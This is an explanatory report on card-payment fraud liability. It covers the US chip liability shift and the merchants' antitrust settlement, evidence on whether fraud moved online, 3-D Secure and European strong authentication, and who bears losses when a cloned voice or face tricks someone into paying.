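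A new terminal could not process chip cards, and so did not protect the shop, until someone had certified that it worked with the payment system. Many shops had to wait. In September 2016, 44 per cent of American merchants had chip terminals but only 29 per cent could accept chip cards, according to the consultancy The Strawhecker Group. About a third of the shops with new terminals were therefore still exposed to the losses they had bought them to avoid. Baergen (2016), in *Only 29% of merchants can accept chip cards, CNP fraud surging anyway*, reported the figures and gave certification delays as the main cause. Her employer, NuData Security, sold rival fraud defences, but other sources also describe the delays.

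Small and medium-sized shops waited longest. Hayashi and colleagues suggested that processors may have certified large merchants first, which would make commercial sense because one large retailer brings a processor far more business than a corner shop. But the rule put the cost of waiting on the shop, which could do little about the delay. The processor bore none of that cost, and the issuer gained from each month of delay because it could keep charging fraud back to the shop. ATM Marketplace's *FIs, card brands benefit from EMV certification delays, lawsuit alleges* (2016) reported that the Miami retailers made a similar complaint in court.

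Retailers had also complained that 1 October fell just before the busiest shopping months of the year, but the networks kept the date.

### Visa's relief for shops

Visa softened the rule in 2016. From 22 July, issuers could no longer charge back counterfeit purchases of less than $25. From October, they could charge back at most ten fraudulent payments on each customer's account and had to cover the rest themselves. Both limits ran until April 2018, according to the law firm Vorys. The U.S. Payments Forum's guide shows that other networks made similar temporary changes.

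The $25 limit spared shops many small disputes but probably not much money, since the average fraudulent stripe payment was about $160. The limit of ten may have mattered more for security, because it gave issuers a reason to block a copied card sooner. An issuer can see every payment on an account and block the card, while a shop sees only the payments made there. Without the limit, an issuer whose customers had chip cards lost little when a criminal used a copied stripe repeatedly in shops without chip readers.

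Visa's relief came almost ten months after the shift began. Neither limit exempted shops that had a terminal but were waiting for certification, so they still had to pay for a counterfeit purchase of $500.

### The merchants' lawsuit

The two Miami businesses sued in March 2016, on behalf of shops across the country. They claimed that Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover had broken antitrust law by agreeing to move fraud losses onto shops, with nearly identical rules that took effect in the same month. They did not claim that the shift itself was unlawful. If one network had kept the old rule, shops could have encouraged customers to use its cards. The shops also sued several banks and EMVCo, the networks' joint standards company, but the judge dismissed those claims. He allowed the case against the four networks to go ahead in the autumn of 2016, as Fortune (2016) reported.

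According to a filing by the shops' lawyers, Robbins LLP's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval of Settlement* (2025), the networks said that each had made its own decision. Discover argued that shops might not have complied if its timetable had differed from its larger rivals'. American Express said that waiting longer than Visa and Mastercard would have "invited fraud to migrate to Amex". This is a problem for anyone planning a liability shift, because a common date keeps criminals from moving to the slowest network, but rivals who agree on one can look like a cartel.

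In September 2024 a federal judge in New York refused to end the case without a trial. The shops had no direct evidence of an agreement, but the judge accepted that they had enough circumstantial evidence for a jury to consider. According to MLex's *Visa, Mastercard, Amex, Discover must face US antitrust case over fraudulent charges* (2024) and the lawyers' filing, this included a common motive, a high level of communication between the networks, and signs that each had acted against its own apparent interest.

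In the same case, the shops' expert calculated that delaying the shift by two years would have saved them $1.45 billion in chargebacks. Estimates by Visa's experts ranged from $25 million to $1.42 billion, depending on how long the delay lasted and which payments it covered. The highest, for a two-year delay covering all the disputed payments, was only about $30 million below the shops' figure. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether the networks, acting separately, would have waited that long. About $1.4 billion is a reasonable guide to the losses that moved to shops between October 2015 and September 2017, though it includes some that acquirers absorbed and some that fell on public bodies.

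The class had about 400,000 merchants, so the average was about $3,600 per merchant over two years, several times the price of a terminal. That is higher than you would expect from the worked example, partly because the class included only merchants that had at least one of these chargebacks. Large retailers probably raised the average too.

All four networks settled before trial and denied wrongdoing. Visa agreed to pay $119.7 million, Mastercard $79.8 million, American Express $20 million and Discover $12.2 million, a total of $231.7 million, according to American Banker's *Visa, Mastercard settle merchant suit for nearly $200M*. The court gave final approval in April 2026, according to Robbins LLP's *Credit Card Chip Settlement*. No court decided whether the networks had broken the law, and the liability shift remains in force.

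The settlements came to about 16 per cent of the shops' own estimate of their losses. According to the official notice to merchants, *If you are a merchant who incurred an unreimbursed EMV/chip Fraud Liability* (Hispanic PR Wire, 2025), the lawyers would ask for a third of the smaller settlements, 27.5 per cent of the larger ones, and up to $5 million in expenses. If the court granted all of it, about $160 million would remain, or roughly $400 for each merchant in the class. Merchants have to file a claim to get a share, and the chargebacks were by then at least eight years old.

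## Did card fraud fall after the shift, or did it move?

Chargebacks changed who paid for counterfeit fraud, which does not in itself reduce it. Counterfeit fraud, the kind that chips can stop, almost disappeared in several countries that adopted them. In the United States it fell less, and on some debit cards it was as high in 2021 as in 2015. Total card fraud kept growing because chips do not protect purchases made online or by phone.

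### American debit cards

The Federal Reserve asks large debit card issuers every two years how much fraud they recorded. In the 2025 briefing that tracked the spread of chip payments, Hayashi used the answers to calculate fraud as a share of in-person spending. The briefing separates two groups of networks. Visa, Mastercard and Discover traditionally asked debit cardholders for a signature, while smaller networks such as Star, NYCE and Pulse grew out of cash-machine networks and asked for a PIN. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026) extended the series to 2023. The table gives the rates in basis points of in-person debit spending.

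| | 2015 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit, signature networks | 9.0 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Counterfeit, PIN networks | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Lost or stolen, signature networks | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Lost or stolen, PIN networks | 1.1 | 1.6 | about 2.2 |

On signature networks, counterfeit fraud fell from $90 per $100,000 of in-person spending in 2015 to $66 in 2017, and was back up to $91 in 2021, even though most of these payments used a chip by then. Meanwhile, fraud with lost and stolen cards almost tripled. On PIN networks, counterfeit fraud rose to $44 per $100,000 in 2017 before dropping.

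These rates rest on some assumptions. The survey covers only issuers with at least $10 billion in assets, whose cards account for more than two-thirds of debit spending. It doesn't record how much of that spending was in person, so Hayashi applied the industry-wide split. If large banks' customers shop online more than other people, the true in-person rates are higher. Hayashi also treated all fraud with lost or stolen cards as in-person fraud, though some of it probably happened online. Hayashi made the same assumptions for every year, so they should affect the level of the rates more than the trend.

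Chips may have held in-person fraud down even if the rate stayed flat, because that fraud was rising before the shift. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018) found in a Federal Reserve study, *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, that the in-person rate on credit cards rose from about 8.9 to 14.3 basis points between 2012 and 2015. Debit fraud might also have kept rising without chips. Nobody can check this directly, since the whole country changed at once.

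### How criminals got round the chip

Hayashi suspects that skimming explains part of the later rise. Criminals copy the skimmed data onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip. When a chip terminal can't read the chip, it falls back to the stripe and sends the copied data to the issuer, as it would have before 2015. Criminals can also look for terminals without chip readers, such as those at many fuel pumps before 2021.

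The evidence on skimming is incomplete. FICO, which sells fraud-detection software, recorded a large increase in skimmed cards in 2022 and 2023, after the counterfeit rate had risen. Hayashi thinks the increase in skimming may have started earlier.

Fallback lets people with a broken chip keep shopping, but it also preserves the old weakness. Canada's domestic debit network, Interac, did not permit fallback, according to ATM Marketplace. American issuers have a reason to be strict about it, since they usually bear the loss, but they may worry more about annoying honest customers.

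The other weakness is the lack of a PIN. Many countries introduced chips and PINs together, but a thief with a stolen American card may face no check. Some PIN networks also began to allow small payments without a PIN. Gerdes and colleagues found that in 2015 fraud accounted for 3.99 basis points of payments and cash withdrawals made with a PIN, and 12.78 of in-person payments made without one. The PIN does not explain the whole difference, because almost all PIN payments were on debit cards or at cash machines, while credit cards, which attract more fraud, rarely used one.

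Fraud on genuine chip cards was already substantial in 2016. Criminals took 8.07 basis points of in-person chip payments, compared with 9.80 of payments without a chip. The average fraudulent chip payment was $216, against $96 for those without a chip. A stolen card works until its owner or the issuer blocks it, so a thief has reason to spend heavily and quickly.

### Why Visa reported a much larger fall

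American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction* reported Visa's own figures, which showed that counterfeit losses at shops with chip terminals were 87 per cent lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. Across all American shops, they were 62 per cent lower. The figure for all shops is the better guide to whether fraud fell, because a criminal who avoids a chip terminal can use the same copied card at a shop without one.

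Even the 62 per cent is hard to reconcile with Hayashi's debit rates. Visa counted losses in dollars and Hayashi calculated them as a share of spending, but adjusting for this widens the gap. Card spending was growing, so Visa's losses must have fallen even faster as a share of spending.

Part of the explanation is that Visa included credit cards, which got chips sooner than debit cards. Credit cards accounted for about 60 per cent of in-person fraud at shops in 2015, according to Gerdes and colleagues' survey of banks. If counterfeit fraud was split the same way and debit losses had stayed level, ending credit card counterfeiting completely would have cut total losses by only about 60 per cent. So debit losses must have fallen too, or Visa must have done better than its rivals.

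Timing probably explains some of the rest. Visa's comparison ended in March 2019, and the rate on the signature networks fell 27 per cent between 2015 and 2017 before climbing back. Visa had also promoted the change to chips, and it compared only two months, the earlier of which was the last before the shift. Most likely, counterfeiting fell a great deal on credit cards, but fell less, and only temporarily, on signature-network debit cards. This remains uncertain because the Federal Reserve has published no comparable estimates for credit cards since 2016.

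### Losses that reached cardholders

The 2015 rule moved losses between issuers and shops without changing cardholders' legal protection, yet cardholders began to lose more. On the signature networks, their losses from in-person debit fraud rose from a small amount in 2011 to 2.5 basis points in 2021 and about 3.3 in 2023. In 2023 they bore nearly a quarter of the total, while shops bore about 6.9 basis points and issuers 4.1.

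The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* (2025) puts cardholders' share of fraud losses on debit and prepaid cards at under 1.8 per cent in 2011 and 21.8 per cent in 2023. Prepaid cards raise the 2023 figure because their holders bore more than half of the fraud losses on them, but cardholders' share also rose for ordinary debit cards. In 2023, cardholders bore 31 per cent of losses from counterfeit fraud, the type they can do least to prevent.

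The cause is unknown. American law caps a debit cardholder's loss at $50 if they report a lost card within two business days and at $500 if they report it later, but the loss can be unlimited if they don't report a fraudulent payment within 60 days of it appearing on a statement. Hayashi found no change in these protections or in the networks' rules between 2011 and 2021, and suggested that customers may have become slower to report fraud or issuers stricter about refunds. If issuers did become stricter, customers have been paying for fraud that neither they nor the liability shift could control. According to the 2026 briefing, financially vulnerable people are more likely to suffer fraud and to bear the loss.

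### Countries that finished earlier

In Canada, losses from skimmed Interac debit cards fell 92 per cent, from C$142 million in 2009 to C$11.8 million in 2015, according to Interac. Of the 2015 losses, C$9.8 million came from stripe terminals outside Canada. About 80 per cent of the fraud in 2014 also happened abroad, including in the United States, according to Digital Transactions' *With EMV's Rise, Debit Card Fraud on Canada's Interac Network Falls* (2015).

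Some Canadian fraud therefore moved abroad, but the sums were much smaller than the losses that disappeared. Interac also said criminals were turning to remote purchases on credit cards, which its debit figures would not include.

British figures follow the same path. *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019), a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, put counterfeit losses on British cards at £47.6 million in 2010 and £24.2 million in 2017, with most of the fraud taking place abroad. UK Finance recorded £4.7 million in 2025. The steepest fall came between 2016 and 2021, while American shops were installing chip terminals. This fits King's suggestion that British cards became safer as the countries where criminals used the copies adopted chips too.

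A country that adopts late can therefore cost cardholders and banks in other countries money, and it also attracts fraud itself. The Atlanta Fed (2020), drawing on Hayashi's research, noted that the American in-person fraud rate was more than three times that of Australia, France or Britain in 2012, 2015 and 2016.

Card networks moved liability to Australian shops in April 2013 and April 2014, but cash machines had until the end of 2016 to accept chips. Counterfeit fraud rose after the shift and did not fall sharply until 2017. King attributes the rise to criminals using copied cards at cash machines that still read the stripe. This is some of the clearest evidence of displacement, because fraud rose where chip protection was missing and fell soon after cash machines had to accept chips.

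France had its own chip cards before the international standard existed, and all its banks were issuing them by 1994. In 2017, counterfeits made up 1 per cent of fraudulent domestic card payments.

Even with PINs, British losses on lost and stolen cards rose from £44.2 million in 2010 to £96.3 million in 2016, and were £109.8 million in 2025. King links the increase to the growing number of payments that need no PIN. UK Finance says criminals also use low-tech methods, such as distracting people or trapping their cards in cash machines.

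By 2023 the United States differed from these countries mainly in its rate of card fraud in shops. The table gives fraud rates in basis points. The American figures cover only debit cards, while the others also include credit cards. The American rates for remote fraud are approximate and come from combining the Federal Reserve's figures for fraud and spending.

| Cards, 2023 | In-person fraud | Remote fraud |
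|---|---|---|
| United States, signature networks | 14.2 | about 20 |
| United States, PIN networks | 5.1 | about 23 |
| Australia | 1.0 | 19.2 |
| European Economic Area | 0.7 | 10.3 |

### Did the fraud move online?

In the first year after the American shift, in-person fraud fell and remote fraud rose by more. The Federal Reserve's 2018 estimates come from a survey of banks for 2012 and 2015 and a survey of card networks for 2015 and 2016.

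| | 2012, banks | 2015, banks | 2015, networks | 2016, networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-person fraud | $2.39bn | $3.89bn | $3.68bn | $2.91bn |
| Remote fraud | $1.56bn | $2.57bn | $3.40bn | $4.57bn |
| All card fraud, basis points | 7.99 | 10.80 | 13.55 | 13.46 |

The two surveys are not directly comparable because the banks' figures include cash withdrawals and the networks' do not, and the 2012 estimate multiplies one month's fraud by 12. Their figures for remote fraud in 2015 differ by more than $800 million. The safest comparison is within the networks' survey, where total fraud barely changed as a share of spending. Counterfeit fraud fell by 14 per cent, from $3.05 billion to $2.62 billion.

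Remote fraud could have risen because people were buying more online, which gives criminals more payments to hide among, because criminals switched from copying cards to using stolen card numbers, or both. If growth in online shopping were the only cause, fraud would stay the same share of online spending. A switch in criminals' methods would raise that share, and the increase should speed up soon after the liability shift.

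The remote fraud rate rose from 15.45 to 18.71 basis points. Working back from the rates, remote spending grew by about 11 per cent in 2016, while remote fraud grew by about 34 per cent. The extra spending would have added about $370 million of fraud at the old rate. The higher rate added the other $800 million, which is close to the $770 million by which in-person fraud fell.

That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because remote fraud rates were already rising before the shift. The rate on debit cards had been rising by one to two basis points a year. If the rate on all cards would have kept rising at that pace without the shift, displacement accounts for only about $300 million to $500 million. This is a rough estimate, since credit cards may have followed a different trend. Gerdes and colleagues also warned against inferring much from two years of data.

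Debit card data, which cover a longer period, show no sudden acceleration in the remote fraud rate after the shift. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States After the Migration*, found that the rate on the signature networks rose from 14.3 to 16.9 basis points between 2013 and 2015, before the shift could have had much effect. It rose by less than two basis points in the next two years and by slightly more than two in the two years after that. Remote spending on these networks increased fivefold between 2011 and 2021, from $360 billion to $1.8 trillion, which would have multiplied remote fraud by five even at an unchanged rate. Most of the increase in the dollar value of remote debit card fraud therefore came from growth in remote spending.

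Hayashi gives two possible reasons why America escaped the surge in online fraud that many other countries had after adopting chips in the 2000s. American criminals could still use copied stripes and stolen cards in shops, so they had less need to move online. Online shopping was also much bigger by 2015, and banks and shops had already bought tools to detect fraud. If the first reason is right, fraud stayed in shops because the protection there was incomplete, so the absence of a surge is hard to count as a success.

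The Federal Reserve's 2025 report states that fraud moved from in-person to remote payments after chips arrived. Remote fraud accounted for 54.3 per cent of debit losses in 2023 at the issuers it surveyed. But remote payments made up almost half of all debit spending by then, so a large share of fraud would have been remote even if no criminal had changed methods.

Industry surveys can make the move to remote fraud look larger. American Banker cited a study for Pulse in which the remote share of debit fraud cases rose from 44 to 70 per cent in one year, while the remote share of payments rose only from 21 to 25 per cent. The Federal Reserve data contain no comparable jump. Hayashi points out that Pulse's average fraud rates give a small bank as much weight as a large one, and the results could also change if different banks took part.

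Other countries provide better evidence of displacement. Australian remote fraud rose sharply in 2014, straight after the liability shifts, and reached 85 per cent of all card fraud by 2017. Australia's overall card fraud rate rose from 3.8 to 7.5 basis points between 2010 and 2017, so growth in spending cannot be the whole explanation. But Australians were also buying more online, where fraud is more common, and that alone would raise the overall rate. A firmer test would compare places where most banks issued chip cards early with places where most issued them late. If remote fraud sped up sooner in the early places, general growth in online shopping would be an unlikely cause. The published figures are national and yearly, which is too coarse for this test.

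Total losses in Britain can mislead because card spending has grown. In King's figures, card fraud losses rose by 55 per cent between 2010 and 2017, from £365.2 million to £566.0 million, but fell slightly as a share of spending, from 7.4 to 7.0 basis points. Losses on remote purchases were £423.5 million in 2025, a little below the £432.3 million of 2016. The number of cases more than doubled to 3.2 million, but the average loss fell from £300 to £132. Over the same period, total card losses fell by only 4 per cent, while UK Finance's ratio of fraud to spending fell by about a third, from 8.4 to 5.7 basis points. UK Finance's ratios seem to run a year behind King's, as the 8.4 appears under 2016 in its figures and under 2015 in King's, but the ratio fell on either dating.

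Remote fraud can also fall after rising. In France, the remote rate fell from 36.4 basis points in 2015 to 26.0 in 2017 as more banks and shops adopted online authentication. Hayashi (2019), in *Payment Card Fraud Rates in the United States Relative to Other Countries*, found that the American remote rate was still lower than the French and Australian ones, although the American in-person rate was much higher. How much fraud moves after a chip shift may therefore depend on how well the next target is already protected.

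### Beyond cards

Criminals can also switch from cards to other kinds of fraud. British losses from online banking fraud rose from £51.2 million in 2011 to £121.4 million in 2017, and King thought that bank accounts might have become easier targets as card security improved. UK Finance first counted authorised payment fraud in 2017 and recorded losses of £236.0 million, nearly a quarter of all payment fraud. Without earlier figures, it is not possible to tell how much of this came from people who would otherwise have copied cards.

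King expected business email compromise to become a significant and perhaps the leading source of fraud in the United States, because it relies on persuading people and so avoids card security. On the available figures, it has not overtaken card fraud. The FBI recorded about $3 billion in losses from it in 2025, compared with $7.5 billion in card fraud in 2016, although the FBI counts only what victims report. Chips could not have prevented these email losses, because the victims made the payments themselves.

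## What happened when the same lever was used for online card payments?

The card networks offered a liability shift for online payments years before one applied to American shops' in-person payments. In 2001 Visa developed 3-D Secure, a system for checking who is using a card online. The networks encouraged shops to adopt it by moving fraud losses from the shop to the issuer. Shoppers knew it as Verified by Visa or Mastercard SecureCode.

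### How 3-D Secure works

An online shop usually sees only the card's details, and it normally bears the loss if the cardholder disputes the payment as fraudulent. 3-D Secure adds a check before the payment:

1. The buyer enters the card details, and the shop sends them through the network with information about the purchase.
2. The issuer decides whether the buyer is the cardholder. In the original version it asked for a password, in a small window on the shop's page.
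3. If the buyer passes, the shop receives a code as evidence of the check.
4. The shop submits the code with the payment, which the issuer approves or declines as usual.

If the payment later proves fraudulent, the issuer bears the loss. Under Visa's 2024 merchant guidelines, a shop can answer a fraud dispute by showing that the payment passed the check. The table gives the usual outcomes, based on *3D Secure liability shift explained*, a guide from the payment-security vendor PCI Proxy.

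| What happened at the checkout | Who bears the fraud |
|---|---|
| The shop did not ask for a check | Shop |
| The shop asked, and the issuer verified the buyer | Issuer |
| The shop asked, but the card was not enrolled or the issuer did not respond | Issuer or shop, depending on the network's rules |

Suppose a criminal buys a $500 television online with stolen card details. A shop without 3-D Secure loses $500, as it would have before the system existed, while a shop that used it loses nothing. The chip rule instead made shops that didn't adopt the technology worse off, because issuers had borne counterfeit losses until the networks moved them to shops without chip terminals.

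Adoption saves the shop $500 in both cases, so the incentive to adopt is the same. However, a shop that did nothing took on a new loss under the chip rule but not under the 3-D Secure rule. Rewarding adoption is therefore gentler on late adopters than punishing delay, although criminals may still target them. Someone has to fund the reward, and here issuers did, by taking on losses that shops used to bear.

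### Why many shops stayed away

The usability consultancy cxpartners watched hundreds of people use shopping websites and found that the check had serious problems with trust and ease of use. Its clients completed fewer sales as a result, according to its *Verified by Visa and Mastercard SecureCode are broken*.

A few lost sales can outweigh what a shop saves by using 3-D Secure. A shop with $1 million of online sales a year and a fraud rate of 20 basis points, about the recent American rate on debit cards, would save at most $2,000 a year. At a 10 per cent profit margin, losing 2 per cent of its sales would reduce its profit by the same amount.

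In some countries shops lost far more than that. The payment company Adyen (2014) found that when shops used 3-D Secure for every payment, completed purchases fell by an average of 43 per cent in the United States and China, and by as much as 55 per cent in Brazil. At the American rate, the shop in the example would give up $43,000 of profit to save $2,000. But completed purchases rose by about 2.5 per cent in Britain and almost 30 per cent in India.

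Adyen's measure combined how many shoppers gave up with how many payments issuers approved, so purchases can rise if issuers trust authenticated payments more and the extra approvals outnumber the abandoned baskets. Digital Transactions reported that Adyen thought issuers in some countries had introduced the system better. In India the law probably mattered too. The central bank had required a second check on online card payments since 2009, so shoppers expected one and issuers had reason to refuse payments without it. Adyen's findings helped promote a tool it sold for using 3-D Secure selectively, but that commercial interest can't easily explain differences this large.

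### Good terms for a weak check

3-D Secure spread anyway, and by 2010 Verified by Visa alone had about 250 million users. That year, in *Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode*, the Cambridge computer scientists Murdoch and Anderson argued that 3-D Secure succeeded because of its liability terms. They wrote that it had "lousy technology" but offered shops and banks a good deal. They considered OpenID and InfoCard, which also let people prove their identity to many websites through one provider, better engineered. But those systems had no agreement on who would pay when something went wrong, so few organisations relied on them.

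The password window had no address bar, so customers could not easily see who was asking for their password. When one of the two researchers first saw the window and rang his bank, it told him the genuine page was a phishing site. Banks could have posted passwords to customers' homes, but to save money most let customers choose one during a purchase, often after giving only a date of birth. Criminals copied the sign-up form. One bank asked for the customer's cash-machine PIN, and another responded to two wrong passwords by letting the user set a new one.

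The technical standard covered the messages between the firms and let each issuer decide how to check the customer. A shop therefore got the same protection whether the issuer had asked for a date of birth or something much harder to steal. An issuer that bore the losses should have wanted a better check, but it could pass the losses on to customers. The Royal Bank of Scotland's terms made customers "financially responsible for all uses" of its version, and customers accepted such terms when they set a password. British law treats a forged signature as void, which had stopped banks from using their terms to charge customers for forged cheques, but no such rule covered passwords.

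The loss could move from the shop to the issuer and then to the customer, who had no say in how the check was designed. This weakens the argument that liability improves security, because that argument depends on the loss staying with whoever chooses the protection.

Murdoch and Anderson documented banks' terms and practices, but they did not count how many customers had to bear fraud losses. Murdoch worked part-time for Cronto, whose product they suggested as one possible stopgap, but their criticism of the password window did not depend on that product. They wanted customers to see the amount and the shop's name before approving a payment with a code. They argued that regulators should let banks move liability to customers only once customers had a device that gave them real control over what they approved.

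### What the later version changed

EMVCo's *EMV 3DS for E-Commerce* (2022) describes the successor to Visa's original system. The shop sends the issuer more data than before, including information about the buyer's device, and the issuer uses it to judge the risk. A low-risk payment can go through without the buyer doing anything. For a riskier one, the issuer can ask for proof such as a one-time passcode or a fingerprint. The standard can also support newer methods, such as logging in with a key stored on a device, according to EMVCo's *Optimising Online Payment Authentication with EMV 3-D Secure*.

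Shops now have more choice about which payments to protect. According to the Merchant Risk Council's *The New Era of Frictionless EMV 3DS*, some shops give up the liability shift for trusted customers in return for a guarantee that the issuer will not interrupt the purchase. This makes sense where fraud is rarer than abandoned purchases.

Other shops may do the reverse with payments they distrust. Ravelin, which sells fraud detection, found that the authentication success rate in the United States had fallen from 82 per cent in 2022. It suggested that shops might be sending highly suspicious payments to 3-D Secure because of the liability shift, and that issuers were rightly rejecting them. If so, issuers get the riskiest payments, and honest customers may have unusual-looking purchases refused.

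### Europe's strong customer authentication rule

The European Union made the check compulsory through its revised Payment Services Directive, which requires strong customer authentication. The requirement took effect for online card payments around 2020. The customer must provide at least two of three things: something only they know, such as a password; something only they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The factors must be independent, so that a criminal who steals one does not also get the other. For remote payments, the resulting code must also be specific to the amount and the recipient, which is close to what Murdoch and Anderson had asked for.

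Payment firms can skip the check for small and contactless payments, recurring payments, payments at ticket machines and toll gates, payments to recipients the customer has listed as trusted, and payments through secure corporate systems. A firm with a low fraud rate can also skip it for a remote payment of up to €500 that it judges to be low-risk. The rule does not cover telephone orders or payments that a shop initiates under an earlier agreement with the customer.

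A payment firm that uses an exemption from strong authentication takes on liability for any unauthorised payment, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*. Under the directive, a customer whose bank did not require strong authentication loses nothing unless they acted fraudulently. A shop or acquirer that did not accept strong authentication must compensate the customer's bank. Each firm can therefore choose between authenticating the customer and accepting liability, but the law limits which payments can skip authentication.

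### Fraud with and without the check

According to EBA and ECB figures, strong authentication covered 64 per cent of card spending in 2024 but only 40 per cent of card payments by number, mainly because people make so many small contactless purchases. Within the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it. When the shop's payment firm was outside the area, the rate without it was three times as high by value and four times by number.

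These ratios are an imperfect measure of what the check achieves. Firms are supposed to exempt safer payments, so the check may do more good than the ratios suggest. But the figures also combine online payments with payments in shops, where fraud is rare for other reasons. The series starts in 2022, after the rule took effect, so it doesn't allow a comparison with earlier years.

The most quoted figure is that card payments to recipients outside the European Economic Area had a fraud rate 17 times that of domestic payments. The EBA and ECB link this to the absence of a legal requirement for strong authentication there. That can explain only part of the gap, because fraud was also much more common outside the area on payments that did have strong authentication. Europeans also probably make more of their domestic payments in shops, where fraud is less common.

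Exempted online payments attracted a good deal of fraud. The table gives the fraud rate on remote card payments without strong authentication in the second half of 2024, by reason for skipping it. The average rate for all remote card payments in 2024 was 9.1 basis points.

| Reason for skipping the check | Fraud rate, basis points |
|---|---|
| Other, including payments reported as outside the rule | 16 |
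| Recurring payment | 13 |
| Payment initiated by the shop | 12 |
| Small payment | 11 |
| Judged low-risk | 8 |
| Recipient on the customer's trusted list | 2 |
| Secure corporate system | 2 |

Payments that firms had judged low-risk were only slightly safer than the average. The "other" group, which made up about a quarter of remote card payments without the check, had the highest fraud rate. The EBA and ECB doubt that all of these payments fell outside the rule and want a closer look at whether firms applied it correctly. They also suggest that criminals aim for payments likely to qualify for an exemption.

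### Stealing the code

Other criminals persuade the customer to pass the check for them. They enter stolen card details in an online shop, which prompts the issuer to send the cardholder a one-time code, and they get the code by posing as the bank. The issuer's records will show a successful authentication.

The message with the code may name the shop and the amount, but the caller can explain both away. If the criminal uses the code to register the card in a digital wallet, the message has no purchase to name, and one code can allow many payments. UK Finance describes both methods as common ways to get round the check in Britain.

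British banks had to apply strong authentication to online card payments from March 2022. Losses from remote purchase fraud fell from £412.5 million in 2021 to £360.5 million in 2023, but the new check may explain only part of this fall, because losses had been dropping since 2018. By 2025 losses were back above their 2021 level, and the number of cases had risen by half since 2023.

UK Finance also credits authentication with reducing the average loss per case. The timing only partly supports this. About three-quarters of the fall in that average between 2016 and 2025 had happened by 2021, before the British deadline, though some banks were already using codes.

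A shop's protection under 3-D Secure depends on a record that the issuer verified the buyer. The record protects the shop whether the issuer asked for a date of birth or a fresh code, and whether the cardholder or a thief typed it in. Liability terms like these can spread a weak method as readily as a strong one, and here they first spread passwords that criminals could easily steal or reset. Europe raised the standard by law, but mainly to stop criminals using stolen details, and a criminal can still get past it by convincing the customer that the caller is the bank. A chip is harder to get past this way because its owner never sees the secret key and cannot read it out over the phone.

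The check protects even less when a deceived customer makes the payment. According to the EBA and ECB, criminals manipulating the payer caused 74 per cent of bank transfer fraud by value in 2024, up from 65 per cent a year earlier. Transfers with strong authentication had a higher fraud rate than those without it. This is partly because banks exempt safe transfers, such as those between a customer's own accounts, but it also fits the shift to deceiving customers. EBA (2025) concluded that the check still works against the frauds it was designed for, and that manipulation needs new defences.

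Customers bore about 85 per cent of the €2.2 billion lost to transfer fraud in 2024, compared with 38 per cent of losses on cards. One possible reason, according to the EBA and ECB, is that some banks treat any payment that passed strong authentication as one the customer authorised. Murdoch and Anderson warned of something similar in 2010, when a password was enough to make the customer responsible.

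## Who pays today when a cloned voice or face obtains a payment?

Suppose a mother in Ohio gets a phone call in her son's voice, saying he has injured someone in a car accident and needs $9,000 for a lawyer within the hour. She sends the money from her banking app and learns that evening that her son was at work all day. Suppose also that a clerk at a 300-person company joins a video call with a fake chief executive and wires $250,000 to a new supplier.

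In most legal systems, the deceived person or company bears the loss. Liability usually depends on who gave the payment instruction, and it makes little difference that a criminal lied to obtain it. Britain is the main exception, because its payment firms must refund most deceived customers.

### American consumers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA) of 1978 covers most electronic payments from Americans' personal accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, implements it through a set of rules called Regulation E. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it "without actual authority" and the consumer got no benefit from it, as the federal judge J. Paul Oetken explained in *Opinion and Order* (2025). The Act's $50 cap on promptly reported debit card losses applies to any such transfer, and the bank has the burden of proof.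 Even careless customers have this protection, because Congress rejected a proposal to make the customer's share of the loss depend on particular kinds of carelessness.

The mother has no such protection, because she made the transfer herself. If the caller had posed as her bank, talked her into reading out a passcode and sent the $9,000 himself, she would probably have lost no more than $50.

Banks sometimes dispute claims of that second kind too. The EFTA excludes transfers made by someone to whom the customer gave a card or code, such as a son who borrows his mother's card and overspends. The official commentary on Regulation E does not apply this exclusion when a criminal got the code through fraud or robbery. This favours deceived customers, but American courts no longer have to defer to a regulator's interpretation of a statute. In *Be Wary of Making Banks Liable Without Fault for Scams*,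 a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Singleton (2026) discusses a recent EFTA case about whether a bank must cover the loss when a customer is tricked into giving a scammer access, and warns against making banks pay when they are not at fault.

Some customers may not get the refunds the EFTA requires. *Banks Say You Authorized It* (Thoelcke, 2026) cites a CFPB report in which banks' reasons for denying fraud claims included that the customer had supplied an account number, PIN or text confirmation. Under the commentary, supplying a PIN to a fraudster does not make the fraudster's transfer authorised, so some of these denials may have been wrong. The article also reports that monthly complaints about domestic money transfers were 1,317 per cent higher in 2025 than in the previous two years. The jump probably reflects a change in how people complain as well as any increase in fraud.

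The CFPB has sometimes forced firms to do better. In January 2025 it ordered Block, which owns the payment app Cash App, to pay $175 million, partly for failing to investigate unauthorised transactions properly, according to *Statement for the Record*, written for a consumer group (Rust, 2026). But the order did not give people who had sent the money themselves a right to a refund, so banks still have little financial reason to stop payments like the mother's.

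### Online wires and the Citibank case

American law is less settled when criminals get into a customer's account and send a wire, a type of bank transfer often used for large sums. The EFTA excludes some transfers that a bank makes for a consumer over networks designed mainly for other purposes, such as the Federal Reserve's Fedwire. Banks have long taken this to exclude all consumer wires, so they apply Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. Article 4A can leave the customer with the whole loss.

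New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Citibank in January 2024 for refusing to refund customers in such cases. She argued that an online wire involves several transfers. The bank takes the money from the customer's account and sends it over the network to a second bank, which pays the recipient. On this view, the EFTA's exclusion covers only the transfer between banks, and the Act protects the customer when the bank takes money from the account. Citibank argued that a wire is a single transaction.

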